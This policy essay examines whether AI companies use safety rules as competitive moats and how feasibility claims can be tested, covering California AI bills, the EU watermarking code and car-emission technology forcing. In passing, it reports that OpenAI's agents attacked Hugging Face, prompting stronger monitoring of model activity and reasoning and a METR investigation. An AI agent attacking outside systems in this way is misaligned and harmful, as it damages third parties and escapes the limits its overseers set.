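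This works for duties whose cost grows with use. Many AI duties, such as writing a safety framework, impose mostly fixed costs. The early theory largely ignored fixed costs, according to Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals' fixed costs*. A fixed cost does not change what a rival spends on one more answer, so it gives the rival no immediate reason to raise its price. It helps the large firm mainly if a rival closes, never starts or has less money to invest. Anyone who accuses a company of using paperwork as a "moat" should therefore be able to name the kind of firm the paperwork would stop.

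Stigler gave a broader reason for suspicion in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually obtains regulation for its own benefit, and that any industry with enough political power will try to keep out newcomers. American aviation regulators, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airline since 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler found that states set looser weight limits where farmers had more trucks, where roads were better, and where railway journeys were longer, so that trucks threatened the railways less.

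The railways clearly influenced the state truck weight limits that Stigler studied, but so did farmers and the condition of the roads. He also noticed that small firms often do better in politics than in the market. Under American oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest 3.8%. AI laws that exempt small developers fit this pattern.

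Stigler's general claim has not held up well. An essay on ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first weakness of his article. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a milder version by the economist Sam Peltzman, in which rules that make drugs or banks safer on balance can still burden small firms more than large ones. Many smaller banks disappeared after the American reforms of 2010. Peltzman's version is more useful for AI because it allows that a safety rule can be worth having even though it helps incumbents.

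People now call the process Stigler described "regulatory capture", though he never used the phrase in the article. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define it as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, it is not regulatory capture when a company supports a law that serves the public interest, even if its reasons are selfish.

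### A $10 million duty and three firms

Suppose a duty costs every covered developer $10 million a year, whatever its size.

| Annual revenue | Share of revenue if everyone is covered | Share if only firms above $500 million are covered |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Just over $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $200 million | 5% | 0 |

If the law covers all firms, the largest firm comes out ahead if the duty brings it more than $10 million a year in extra profit. If it makes 50 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it would have to win more than $20 million a year in sales from weaker rivals, or 0.1% of its revenue.

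A revenue threshold reverses this advantage over the smallest firm, because the large firm now pays and the small one does not. A firm just over the threshold remains at a disadvantage to the large firm. A developer that grows from $499 million to $501 million in revenue also takes on a $10 million cost for $2 million in extra sales. The legislature could soften this jump by phasing in the duty.

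A compute threshold tracks the model's likely power more closely than it tracks the firm's ability to pay. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would spend $10 million, or 20% of its revenue, on the duty, but a company that can afford such a training run also has investors' money to spend. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought the barrier-to-entry argument "just simply doesn't apply" to billion-dollar training runs, for which $10 million is 1% of the cost. But a fixed compute threshold will cover more firms as chips become cheaper, so a company that supports one today may be helping to burden its future rivals.

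SB 53 combines the two kinds of threshold. This protects start-ups, but it also spares a well-funded laboratory with little revenue from the heaviest duties, however dangerous its model is.

### What developers have said, and when

Opponents of SB 1047 argued both that companies could not comply and that the bill would help the largest ones. Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, a collection made by opponents, quotes the AI Alliance on the bill's "technically infeasible requirements" and Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, who said that the red tape "effectively cements the biggest tech players as winners". Both claims can be true only if large firms could comply and smaller ones could not. That is an argument about cost, and the bill's $100 million threshold excluded most small firms.

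OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which counts against the claim that it would have shielded them from competition. They may have expected its liability rules to hurt them more than the burden on competitors would help them.

OpenAI has changed its position on regulation several times. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capability. A licence is the most direct form of the entry control that Stigler described, though Altman also said the rules should not hold back smaller companies and open-source projects. In August 2025 OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* argued for consistent federal rules, which it said would "level the playing field for start-ups", and warned about the cost of compliance: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage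 teams often cannot."

A year later, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and evaluation. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control systems company AI Squared, said this could create a "moat" against newer developers, but that the protections might be necessary anyway.

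After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI strengthened its monitoring, which it said took "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research. OpenAI has already done much of this work, so a law requiring monitoring would burden it little, while a rival without monitoring would have to do all of it. But the same incident gave OpenAI a strong safety reason for the request, so nobody can infer its motive from the request alone. Monitoring during development would not shut out developers of open-weight models, who still control a model at that stage. Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said frontier requirements should cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" and leave out start-ups.

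Anthropic had mixed feelings about SB 1047, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who feared that the tests the bill required would soon become outdated. Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly. According to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Amodei liked SB 53's distinction between large and small companies because he did not want Anthropic to hurt competition or be accused of it.

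In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Amodei replied in a public statement that harming start-ups would make no sense because many of them were Anthropic's customers, and that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties.

The exemption is a strong answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted to burden start-ups. The claim about customers is weaker, since a start-up that buys Claude differs from one that trains a competing model. Sacks's charge would be stronger if Anthropic asked for rules that covered smaller developers. In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory outside testing of models above a compute threshold, with power to block their release, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Such a rule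 would also let regulators block Anthropic's own models, but without a revenue floor it would cover a start-up that had trained one large model. The details of any exemption would therefore be better evidence of the rule's effect on competition than Anthropic's support for it.

### SB 813 and AB 1405

In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on auditing that both companies had endorsed. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a voluntary system for assessing AI. The state will approve "independent verification organizations", which must have suitable expertise and be independent of the companies they assess, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from his office. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a registry of AI auditors and sets rules on their independence and transparency.

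In July, the nonprofit Fathom was sponsoring SB 813, with support from AI safety groups and opposition from several technology trade associations. Anthropic endorsed the two bills in August. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reports that OpenAI endorsed them only hours before Newsom signed them. Lehane conceded that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills it now supported, and said that a recent jump in AI capabilities had changed its mind.

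OpenAI's endorsement is weak evidence about what audits cost, because both houses had already passed the bills and SB 813 requires nothing of developers. In July the company had taken a more expensive position by backing compulsory audits in Illinois. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that has often criticised OpenAI, said he was pleasantly surprised.

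The two laws could still affect competition. If business customers start to insist on an assessment, a large developer can get one more easily than a small one. AB 1405 puts its burden on auditors, so expensive registration would favour big consulting firms over the small nonprofits that do most AI evaluation now. Who writes the standards will also affect competition. The June text of SB 813 would have given AI businesses two of the seven seats on a standards commission, one of them for a company with fewer than 100 workers. In describing the signed law, the senator's office mentions working groups but no commission.

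### Money and influence

Companies and investors also spend on elections. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy", and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said many elected officials took this to mean opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. In 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political committee that announced more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light national rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

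Such sums show how much the donors care, but not whether a developer can meet a particular duty. They can cast doubt on a claim that compliance is too expensive. If a disclosure law costs a firm $1 million a year, $100 million would pay for ten firms to comply for ten years. Donors who spend that much probably fear something other than the paperwork, such as lawsuits, conflicting state laws or stricter rules later, and a legislator can ask them which.

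Wei and colleagues studied industry influence through 17 interviews in early 2024 with staff and experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly American.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by presenting regulation as a threat in a race with China | 15 |
| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Funding or working with academics | 10 |
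| Managing information, usually by withholding it | 9 |
| Technical or social status | 7 |
| The media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. The majority worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. One of these said that companies were not trying to build regulatory moats because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully, a reason that no longer holds for the largest developers. The study counted opinions rather than cases and excluded anyone then employed by a developer of general-purpose AI. Its main finding is consistent with *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such moats in recent decades. Without other information, a legislator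 should therefore expect developers to overstate the difficulty of meeting a requirement more often than the ease, though the requests of 2026 make this less certain.

Feasibility disputes are technical, and a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds" because they are far more able to produce statistics than their critics are.

### Tests that do not depend on motives

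A self-interested claim can be true, so legislators should use a speaker's interests to decide how carefully to check the claim, not whether to believe it. Outsiders can check the answer to each of the following questions.

| Question | Reason to doubt "it can't be done" | Reason to doubt "it's easy for everyone" |
|---|---|---|
| Does the firm already do it? | It does so for one product or in one country | It relies on tools or staff that smaller firms lack |
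| Does it promise it to customers? | Its contracts guarantee it | The contracts exclude liability if it fails |
| Did it comply soon after an earlier rule required it? | It met the deadline after predicting it could not | It needed several extensions |
| Will it open the data? | It keeps its failed attempts secret | It will not publish its costs and error rates |

In a 2025 letter quoted by PYMNTS, OpenAI wrote that the EU code it was about to sign "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". A company that has agreed to meet requirements in Europe can hardly call similar ones impossible in California. It can reasonably object to duplicate paperwork, and OpenAI proposed that California accept the European code instead. Similarly, OpenAI's announcement that it monitors its Astra model's full activity, including its written reasoning, would make it hard for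 the company to call such monitoring infeasible later.

A contract is better evidence of what a developer can do than a press release, because a customer can sue if the developer breaks it. If a developer guarantees a hospital that every access to patients' data is logged, the developer cannot plausibly tell a legislature that such logs are impossible. The guarantee may cover only customers who pay extra, though, so it does not show that the developer could afford to log everyone's use.

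When a firm complies after a deadline, that is strong evidence that the requirement was feasible for that firm. OpenAI launched its text watermark within months of the EU duty taking effect, after holding back an earlier version for years. But a list of firms that complied leaves out those that left the market or dropped a product, so a legislator should count them too.

The request for data is the hardest to evade. A developer that says screening would cost $50 million can show the legislature's analysts its computing bills, staff hours and the methods it tried, in confidence if necessary. Anthropic says it is giving a team from the evaluator METR employee-like access, which would let outsiders check some such claims. Legislators can give less weight to a figure that nobody may inspect, though a refusal doesn't prove exaggeration, because the data may contain real secrets.

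When a firm supports a safety requirement, it is also useful to ask whether it would still do so if smaller rivals were exempt. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted such exemptions, which is evidence against a plan to crush start-ups, but the requirements could still give them an advantage over mid-sized competitors.

### Researchers, vendors and advocates

People who publish feasibility demonstrations also have interests. A research team gains citations and funding if its method becomes the legal standard. A vendor of compliance software gains if lawmakers believe a duty is easy to meet with its product but hard to meet otherwise. An advocacy group gains influence and donations from winning.

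*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined self-citation in 2,664 public comments on 40 US government requests about AI. More than half of the 779 commenters checked for self-citation cited their own organisation's work at least once. Thirty-eight commenters, including 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Universities' own work made up 40% of the research they cited, compared with 16% for businesses. Businesses' self-citations were mostly to papers that had not yet passed peer review, while universities' were mostly to published papers.

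Citing one's own work isn't a fault in itself, since the people who built a watermark are often the only ones who have tested it. But a legislator should count a demonstration and three later papers by the same team as one source. Tran and colleagues also found that businesses supplied less evidence than most other groups. Comments from governments, universities, trade associations and civil society groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. The study left out reports attached to comments, so it may have missed some of the companies' evidence.

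The four questions apply to researchers with small changes. Has anyone outside the team run the method? Does the team use it in its own products or services? Did the results hold up the next time someone tried to break them? Are the code, data and failed runs public?

Funding is worth examining even when the amount seems minor. METR used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to an article reposted by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, and it used a model from the same family as the attackers. These ties don't justify dismissing METR's findings, which were unflattering to OpenAI, but they are a reason for someone with other funding and another company's model to repeat part of the analysis.

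Vendors are more believable when they speak against their own interest. Kimura's company would probably sell more control systems if California required monitoring, so his warning that monitoring could hurt small developers deserves more weight than his remark that the protections may be needed. A vendor who says that compliance is easy should show that a firm can comply with another company's product, or with none, and state the price.

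Advocates for regulation can help incumbents without meaning to. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls such advocates "Baptists", after the theory that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers for profit. It argues that they focus policymakers on harms, which lets industry lobbyists shape the resulting rules in their favor. The theory suits the think tank's preference for less regulation and, like the charge of capture, makes opponents easy to dismiss.

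Advocates' concessions are more informative than their affiliations. When Calvin, then working for one of SB 1047's sponsors, admitted that developers might be unable to specify their tests in advance, he gave opponents a point they could use against the bill.

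## Presenting a demonstration to lawmakers, and what it has changed

A researcher who presents a result to a legislature is better off making concessions like Calvin's before an opponent forces them. Legislative staff may have only an afternoon to read the paper, and most readers will never see the limits of the result unless they appear on the same page as it.

### A one-page submission

The nine-entry form below is filled in for Meta's TextSeal2 watermark, which Sander and colleagues tested. The claim it answers comes from a briefing that the law firm Clifford Chance (2026) wrote after an industry roundtable supported by Amazon. Participants doubted that watermarks in text and some other kinds of content could last and be reliably detected at scale. The briefing proposed that the EU's code of practice exempt all free-form text, especially text that a model writes in real time.

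| Entry | TextSeal2 |
|---|---|
| Clause addressed | Article 50(2) of the AI Act, and the code's call for a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens |
| Claim rebutted | Nobody can reliably detect a watermark in text that a model writes in real time |
| Test conditions | An open model, Qwen3.5-9B, explained topics in simple terms, with speculative decoding switched on |
| Threat model | A user who copies the answer or swaps random words, but does not have another model rephrase it |
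| Error rates | Missed 11% of 200-token answers when set to flag 0.1% of unmarked texts; far worse on mathematics |
| Cost | Within 0.9% of normal generating time; no figure for running a detection service |
| Who can reproduce it | Any laboratory that can run the open model, though the comparison with OpenAI's textGrain relies on Meta's copy of it |
| What it does not show | Detection after machine paraphrase, detection across providers, or compliance by a firm that does not control its model |
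| When it will be out of date | When the model, the decoding method or the paraphrasing tools change; retest by 2 February 2027, when the code's interoperability deadline falls |

The completed form answers only half of the roundtable's objection. It provides good evidence that a detector can find a watermark in text generated at production speed. But it also states that the watermark does not last, because machine paraphrase removed almost every watermark in Meta's tests. If a submission claimed to refute the whole objection, anyone at the hearing could disprove that claim by having a second chatbot paraphrase a watermarked answer.

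Someone will also quote a single sentence from the page, so the researcher should write one that stays accurate on its own. "The detector found the mark in 89 of 100 unedited answers, and in almost none after another program had rephrased them" remains accurate if a lobbyist drops the second half, because the first half includes the word "unedited". The page should also give the number of texts behind each error rate. Supporting a false-alarm rate of 0.1% by counting alone takes about 3,000 unmarked texts without a false alarm.

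An expiry date on a result protects legislators who rely on it. Without one, a committee member could have kept citing the original claim that the TAR safeguard withstood 5,000 steps of retraining after its designers had abandoned that figure.

Proposing wording for the clause also helps, since a committee can adopt a sentence more easily than a finding. But researchers may propose the standard that their own method meets. A minimum of 85% detection for unedited 200-token answers with speculative decoding on would suit TextSeal2 but rule out OpenAI's recipe, which Meta measured at 84%. A one-point gap in Meta's own test is a poor reason to put a competitor in breach of the law. Researchers should state who else could meet the number they propose.

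### How the EU's code changed in six months

It is harder to find out whether such a submission changes anything, because a clause that changes after a demonstration may have changed for some other reason. The case for influence is stronger if the drafters knew of the result, the new wording matches something specific in it, and no other explanation fits as well. The EU's code on marking AI content is a good place to look because its drafters published two versions before the final one.

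Independent experts wrote the drafts. *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) drew on 187 written submissions and three workshops, and was open for comment until 23 January 2026. *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) was much revised. It came out in March and was open for comment until the 30th. The Commission published the final code on 10 June.

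| Requirement on companies that sign | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata in files | Required | Required | Required |
| Watermark in text | Required | Required, except in very short text where it would be unreliable | Expected above 200 tokens |
| Logs or fingerprints of output | Required where other marks fall short | Optional | Optional |
| Marks built into open-weight models | Required | No separate duty; marking at the model level encouraged | Marking at the model level encouraged |
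| Detectors that work without a mark | Required of model providers | Optional | Optional |
| Record of the steps by which people and AI made the content | Required where technically possible | Optional | Optional |
| Free tool for detecting the firm's marks | Required | Required | Required, but smaller firms may charge if running it is expensive, and firms may restrict text detectors |
| Finding the right company's detector | Shared verifier, or directions in the output | Public second watermark in images, audio and video, and a shared repository | A working solution by 2 February 2027 |

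Most of the loosening took place between December and March. All three versions kept the basic obligations to mark content and to let others detect the marks, and some requirements became stricter. The December draft called only for low error rates on texts that developers had not used to build the system. The March draft also called for signatories to report how those rates varied with the length, predictability and subject of the content, and how often attacks succeeded. Under that draft, signatories could not cite limits on time or money to avoid the marking and detection duties altogether.

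The March draft also gave demonstrations a formal role. A signatory could replace the required layers of marking with one or more other techniques if independently verified benchmarks proved that they did at least as well on all four of the Act's criteria. A researcher with a better method could then have taken it to a regulator instead of having to persuade a legislature.

### Which changes the evidence explains

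The Commission paid for three technical studies, on text, audio, and images and video. They were meant to inform the code (European Commission, *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content*, 2026). LexisNexis (2025) reports a plan to present the preliminary findings to AI companies and other stakeholders at a workshop on 4 September 2025, before the drafting began, and the December draft lists commissioned studies among its sources. So the drafters had at least some of this evidence in time to use it.

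In the text study, Puccetti found that no single method meets all the Act's requirements, and all three versions of the code rely on the same finding to justify combining techniques. This is probably the clearest sign that the studies influenced the code. But according to the December draft, the public consultation and expert advice also recommended several layers, so the study may have confirmed what the drafters had already heard from many others.

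The new tests in the March draft are more likely to reflect Puccetti's influence, because they match his work more specifically. He defined reliability partly as how consistently a technique works across different purposes and subjects, and the March draft's definition included the same kind of variation. He finished his manuscript in January 2026, between the two drafts. But any watermark specialist could have made the same suggestion during the January workshops, so the timing and resemblance do not prove that he influenced the draft.

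On open-weight models, the code moved away from the study. The December draft required structural marking, as Puccetti suggests, though its glossary described the security of such a mark as "inherently limited" because the key has to be distributed with the model. The requirement had been removed by March. Its technical weakness may have been a factor, but the chairs explained the general loosening of the code by saying they had made voluntary whatever went beyond the scope of the Act. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) notes that Article 50 places duties on the providers of AI systems, not on those who only supply a model.

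If that was the reason, a perfect demonstration of structural marking would not have saved the clause. Clifford Chance instead says that the reception of the December draft showed it was not workable enough, and that the later changes reflected a rethink of how to implement the Act in practice. Both accounts could be true, since a company that finds a duty impractical has good reason to look for a legal argument against it. But a researcher who wanted to restore the duty would need to know which objection the drafters had accepted.

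The code gives a technical reason for leaving one duty optional. According to Slaughter and May, the final text states that detectors that work without a mark are not yet mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements. The drafters therefore accepted the objection that this is not yet possible. They also took cost into account by letting smaller signatories charge for detection.

The history of the 200-token threshold can also be traced. In December the drafters asked for advice on thresholds for very short texts, in March they made an exception without a number, and in June they set the number at 200. They may have followed researchers, who had been testing on passages of this length for years, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2023. OpenAI also tested on passages of this length, but it announced its watermark in October, four months after the code.

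Industry's requests in May 2026 were less successful than its earlier ones. Clifford Chance's briefing is dated 22 May, nearly two months after comments closed and less than three weeks before publication, though participants may well have made the same points earlier.

- It wanted watermarking to be one voluntary technique among several, but the final code kept it as a normal part of marking.
- It wanted every free-form text exempt, but the code still calls for a watermark in the longer ones. Bristows' *The European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* does list free-form text, along with some closed systems, as an exception to the rule that companies must combine several techniques.
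- It argued that altering even a few characters of a computer program might break it. On this point the Commission's draft guidelines, published earlier that month, had already treated source code as outside the marking duty, as the briefing itself notes.

Some of the briefing's evidence would have supported a narrower request. It cites a rise of roughly 20% in bandwidth from watermarking video in some implementations, which is a real cost for a video company but not evidence about the cost of marking text. Readers of such briefings should check that the figure and the exemption concern the same kind of content.

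No company's detection rate became a legal minimum. PLMJ, a Portuguese law firm, notes that the code sets no specific quantitative measure of effectiveness, so a submission reporting error rates could affect whether a duty existed, and for what length of text, but not how well a mark had to perform.

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). Black Forest Labs and Synthesia, which both took part in the roundtable, were among those that signed the providers' section. They may have found the final text workable, or only decided that explaining a different approach to the authorities would be more trouble than signing.

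In the EU, there is better evidence that the rule influenced the demonstrations than that the demonstrations influenced the rule. An unnamed Commission official, quoted in Center for Data Innovation's *The AI Act's AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep* (2024), said that the EU had adopted the marking duty expecting that "over time the technology will mature". Google published its large live trial in October 2024, after the Act was in force, so that publication cannot have influenced the vote. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their text watermarks only once the duty applied, and OpenAI said it was acting to comply.

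### Training on openly licensed text

A dispute about copyright has the same form. OpenAI told a House of Lords inquiry into large language models that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". In the same written evidence, which became widely known in January 2024, it said that training only on books and drawings more than a century old might be an interesting experiment but would not produce systems that met people's needs.

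For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester and colleagues collected eight terabytes of text that was either in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. The text came from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, books and encyclopedias. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. Both performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing.

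The Washington Post reported in June 2025 that more than two dozen researchers had worked on the collection. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the project's leaders, told the newspaper that people had checked the material by hand, and that adding more chips would not by itself speed up this kind of work.

How much of OpenAI's claim this refutes depends on which words count.

| Reading of the claim | Effect of the Common Pile |
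|---|---|
| No model can learn without any copyrighted text | Not tested, because most openly licensed text is still under copyright and its owners have given permission |
| The only alternative is text more than a century old | Refuted, since the collection includes recent papers and code |
| Nobody can train a useful model without taking text that its owners have not licensed | Refuted for models at the level of the small Llama models of 2023 |
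| Nobody can train a leading model that way | Not refuted |

The last reading is closest to what OpenAI wrote. The paper's eight terabytes of text come to about two trillion tokens at four bytes each, before the researchers discarded anything, while Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on more than 15 trillion. A developer could accept every result in the paper and still say that there is far too little openly licensed text to train a frontier model, and that the hand checking shows how expensive it would be to collect more. The paper contains no answer to this argument, but it does shift the debate from whether anyone can train on permitted text to how much of it exists and what licences for the rest would cost.

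Supporters of the project read it more generously. When the collection came out, Biderman wrote that the common belief that unlicensed text drives performance was unjustified, and that she expected models trained on open text to improve as more of it became available. Engadget's writer said the work punctured a common industry argument but doubted that it would change what companies did. Both statements are fair, as long as readers don't take "punctured" to mean that a company could now rebuild its best model from open text.

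It is hard to show that the Common Pile influenced Parliament. The Lords committee's February 2024 report, published more than a year before the Common Pile existed, had already sided with copyright owners against the use of their work without permission. In June 2025, within days of the project's release, Parliament settled a dispute over copyright amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill. That dispute had lasted months, so the release can hardly explain the result. The Act does require ministers to report on the use of copyright works in AI development, and a demonstration of this kind could help them estimate how far licensed text can meet developers' needs.

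### What research on legislatures adds

Studies from other fields explain why influence is hard to trace. Carol Weiss argued in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) that officials seldom apply a finding directly to a decision. They also use research as ammunition for a position they already hold, or commission it to delay a decision, and its ideas spread slowly until people forget where they came from. The Common Pile has mostly served as ammunition so far. The proposition that no single marking technique is enough may have spread slowly, and it had several possible sources by the time it reached the code.

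Timing and contact seem to matter a good deal. Oliver and colleagues (2014) reviewed 145 studies, mostly in health, of what helps or hinders policymakers in using evidence. Among the most common barriers were lack of access to relevant research and research that arrived too late. Working relationships between researchers and policymakers were among the most common aids. The EU's process did badly on timing because the Commission published its three studies on 8 May 2026, after both comment periods had closed. A small company or charity that had missed the workshop therefore could not cite them in its comments.

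*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021) is one of the few studies that can separate the effects of evidence from what merely came after it. Crowley, Scott and colleagues randomly assigned offices in the US Congress to a programme that put them in touch with researchers on child and family policy. Those offices later rated research as more useful for understanding issues than the other offices did, and the bills they introduced made more use of it. Because the assignment was random, the programme is the likely cause. But introducing a bill that mentions research is very different from changing a clause, and researchers on child policy rarely face companies that say a requirement is technically impossible.

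Drafters could provide better evidence about AI rules without an experiment. In the March draft's covering note, they explained the removal of several duties in one sentence about scope and did not list them. If they had put a short reason beside each change (beyond the Act, not yet reliable, too expensive for small firms), outsiders could have seen which objections they had accepted and which of those a demonstration might answer.

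## Setting a requirement before anyone has met it

The EU's code made one duty optional because detectors that work without a mark were not yet good enough. It could instead have required such detectors from a later date and left companies to develop them. This would have been a technology-forcing rule, which sets a standard that existing technology cannot meet and a date for meeting it. The United States has used such rules for half a century, mostly for cars, factories and power plants.

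### The 90% cut in car emissions

California at first waited for a demonstration before requiring exhaust controls on new cars. The Air & Waste Management Association's *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations* (2009) contrasts this approach with technology forcing. Under a 1960 state law, the requirement took effect only once officials had approved at least two working devices. In 1964 they approved four, all from companies outside the car industry. Car makers had said they could not fit controls before the 1967 models, but after the approvals they fitted their own to the 1966 models.

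In December 1970, without waiting for anyone to show it could be done, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require 1975 model cars to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than the limits for 1970 models allowed. Nitrogen oxides had to fall by as much a year later. Congress based these figures on health research, not engineering. Senator Thomas Eagleton told a US Senate hearing that, according to government data, protecting the public would require cuts of between 92.5% and 99%, depending on the pollutant.

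The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, an archive of industry warnings collected by supporters of regulation, quotes the car manufacturers' association as saying that its members would be "forced to shut down". Lee Iacocca of Ford said the bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles".

Congress took the risk seriously enough to include what one senator called an "escape hatch". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the 1975 standards for one year if four conditions held:

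- the suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health;
- the manufacturer had made every effort in good faith;
- the manufacturer had established that the technology was not available in time;
- a study by the National Academy of Sciences, along with other information, had not shown otherwise.

### Who had to prove it

In 1972 Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and the truck maker International Harvester applied for suspensions. EPA refused, and the companies challenged the refusal in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The court's decision, *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), is still one of the best guides to arguing about unfinished technology.

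EPA had data on 500 test cars. Only one had met the 1975 limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles over which a car had to stay within them. EPA therefore predicted what the cars would do:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

EPA predicted a car's later emissions by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a factor. For hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, EPA used a factor of 0.80, which meant that the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.30 grams a mile at 4,000 miles would end at 0.24 grams by EPA's factor, which was under the limit of 0.41, but at 0.75 by the Academy's. General Motors had hardly tested the best type of catalytic converter (a device that turns exhaust gases into less harmful ones), so EPA started with the emissions of the company's cars without converters and assumed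 that a converter would work as well on them as it had on cars that were mostly Fords.

The court rejected the manufacturers' argument that "available" meant available in 1972. EPA could take into account progress it expected in the two years before production began, as long as it relied on reasons and not a "crystal ball". The companies had to present evidence first, since they held the test data, and their failed tests met that burden. EPA then had to show that its prediction was reliable. The judges thought it had not, noting that its case rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car.

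The judges also compared the harm from the two possible mistakes. A needless one-year delay would do little environmental harm, because the rules for 1974 models already cut hydrocarbons by 80% from uncontrolled levels. If EPA refused a delay and the technology failed, the agency would probably have to relax the standard at the last minute, which would hurt whichever company had prepared best. Ford, which seemed to be ahead of General Motors, could have ended up selling cars that cost more and drove worse than its rival's.

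The court did not put numbers on this, but a legislator can. If wrongly refusing a delay does ten times as much harm as wrongly granting one, delay is the better choice whenever the chance that firms will fail to meet the requirement exceeds one in eleven. The ratio could easily be reversed for an AI rule. Delaying a rule on releasing model weights by a year might allow a release that nobody can undo, so the same reasoning could favour refusing the delay.

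Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but did not think judges could assess deterioration factors. He would have required EPA to open its methods to challenge before deciding. EPA published its technical appendix more than two months after its decision, so the companies could criticise the calculations only in court.

### What the deadline achieved

The court sent the case back, and in 1973 EPA granted the delay. It set interim limits for 1975 of 1.5 grams a mile for hydrocarbons and 15 for carbon monoxide, still about 63% and 56% below the 1970 limits, and tighter ones for California. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* argues that the technology would have developed more slowly without the state's pressure.

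The interim limits were strict enough to change how cars were built. A historical study published by CARB, the California Air Resources Board, found that almost all manufacturers fitted catalytic converters to their 1975 models, and that the rules affected total car sales only slightly. No manufacturer shut down, but Congress postponed the full cut in hydrocarbons until 1980 and in carbon monoxide until 1981, and loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams a mile.

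The manufacturers therefore probably could not have met the original standard in 1975, but they were wrong about what the law would do to them. In the terms used for AI rules, they had a good case for "not possible yet" and used it to argue against the law. A later type of converter, which also treats nitrogen oxides, could meet even the original limits. According to a US Department of Transportation report, its core technology came from firms outside the car industry, mainly catalyst makers. A legislature that asks only the regulated companies what is possible will not hear from such firms.

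The provision for delays also gave EPA useful information, because a company that wanted a delay had to hand over its test results, and EPA could subpoena the results of others. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* studies the suspension hearings of 1972 to 1975 as a way for regulators to produce knowledge for themselves and for other firms. AI companies, by contrast, don't have to publish their failed attempts before claiming that a requirement is impossible to meet.

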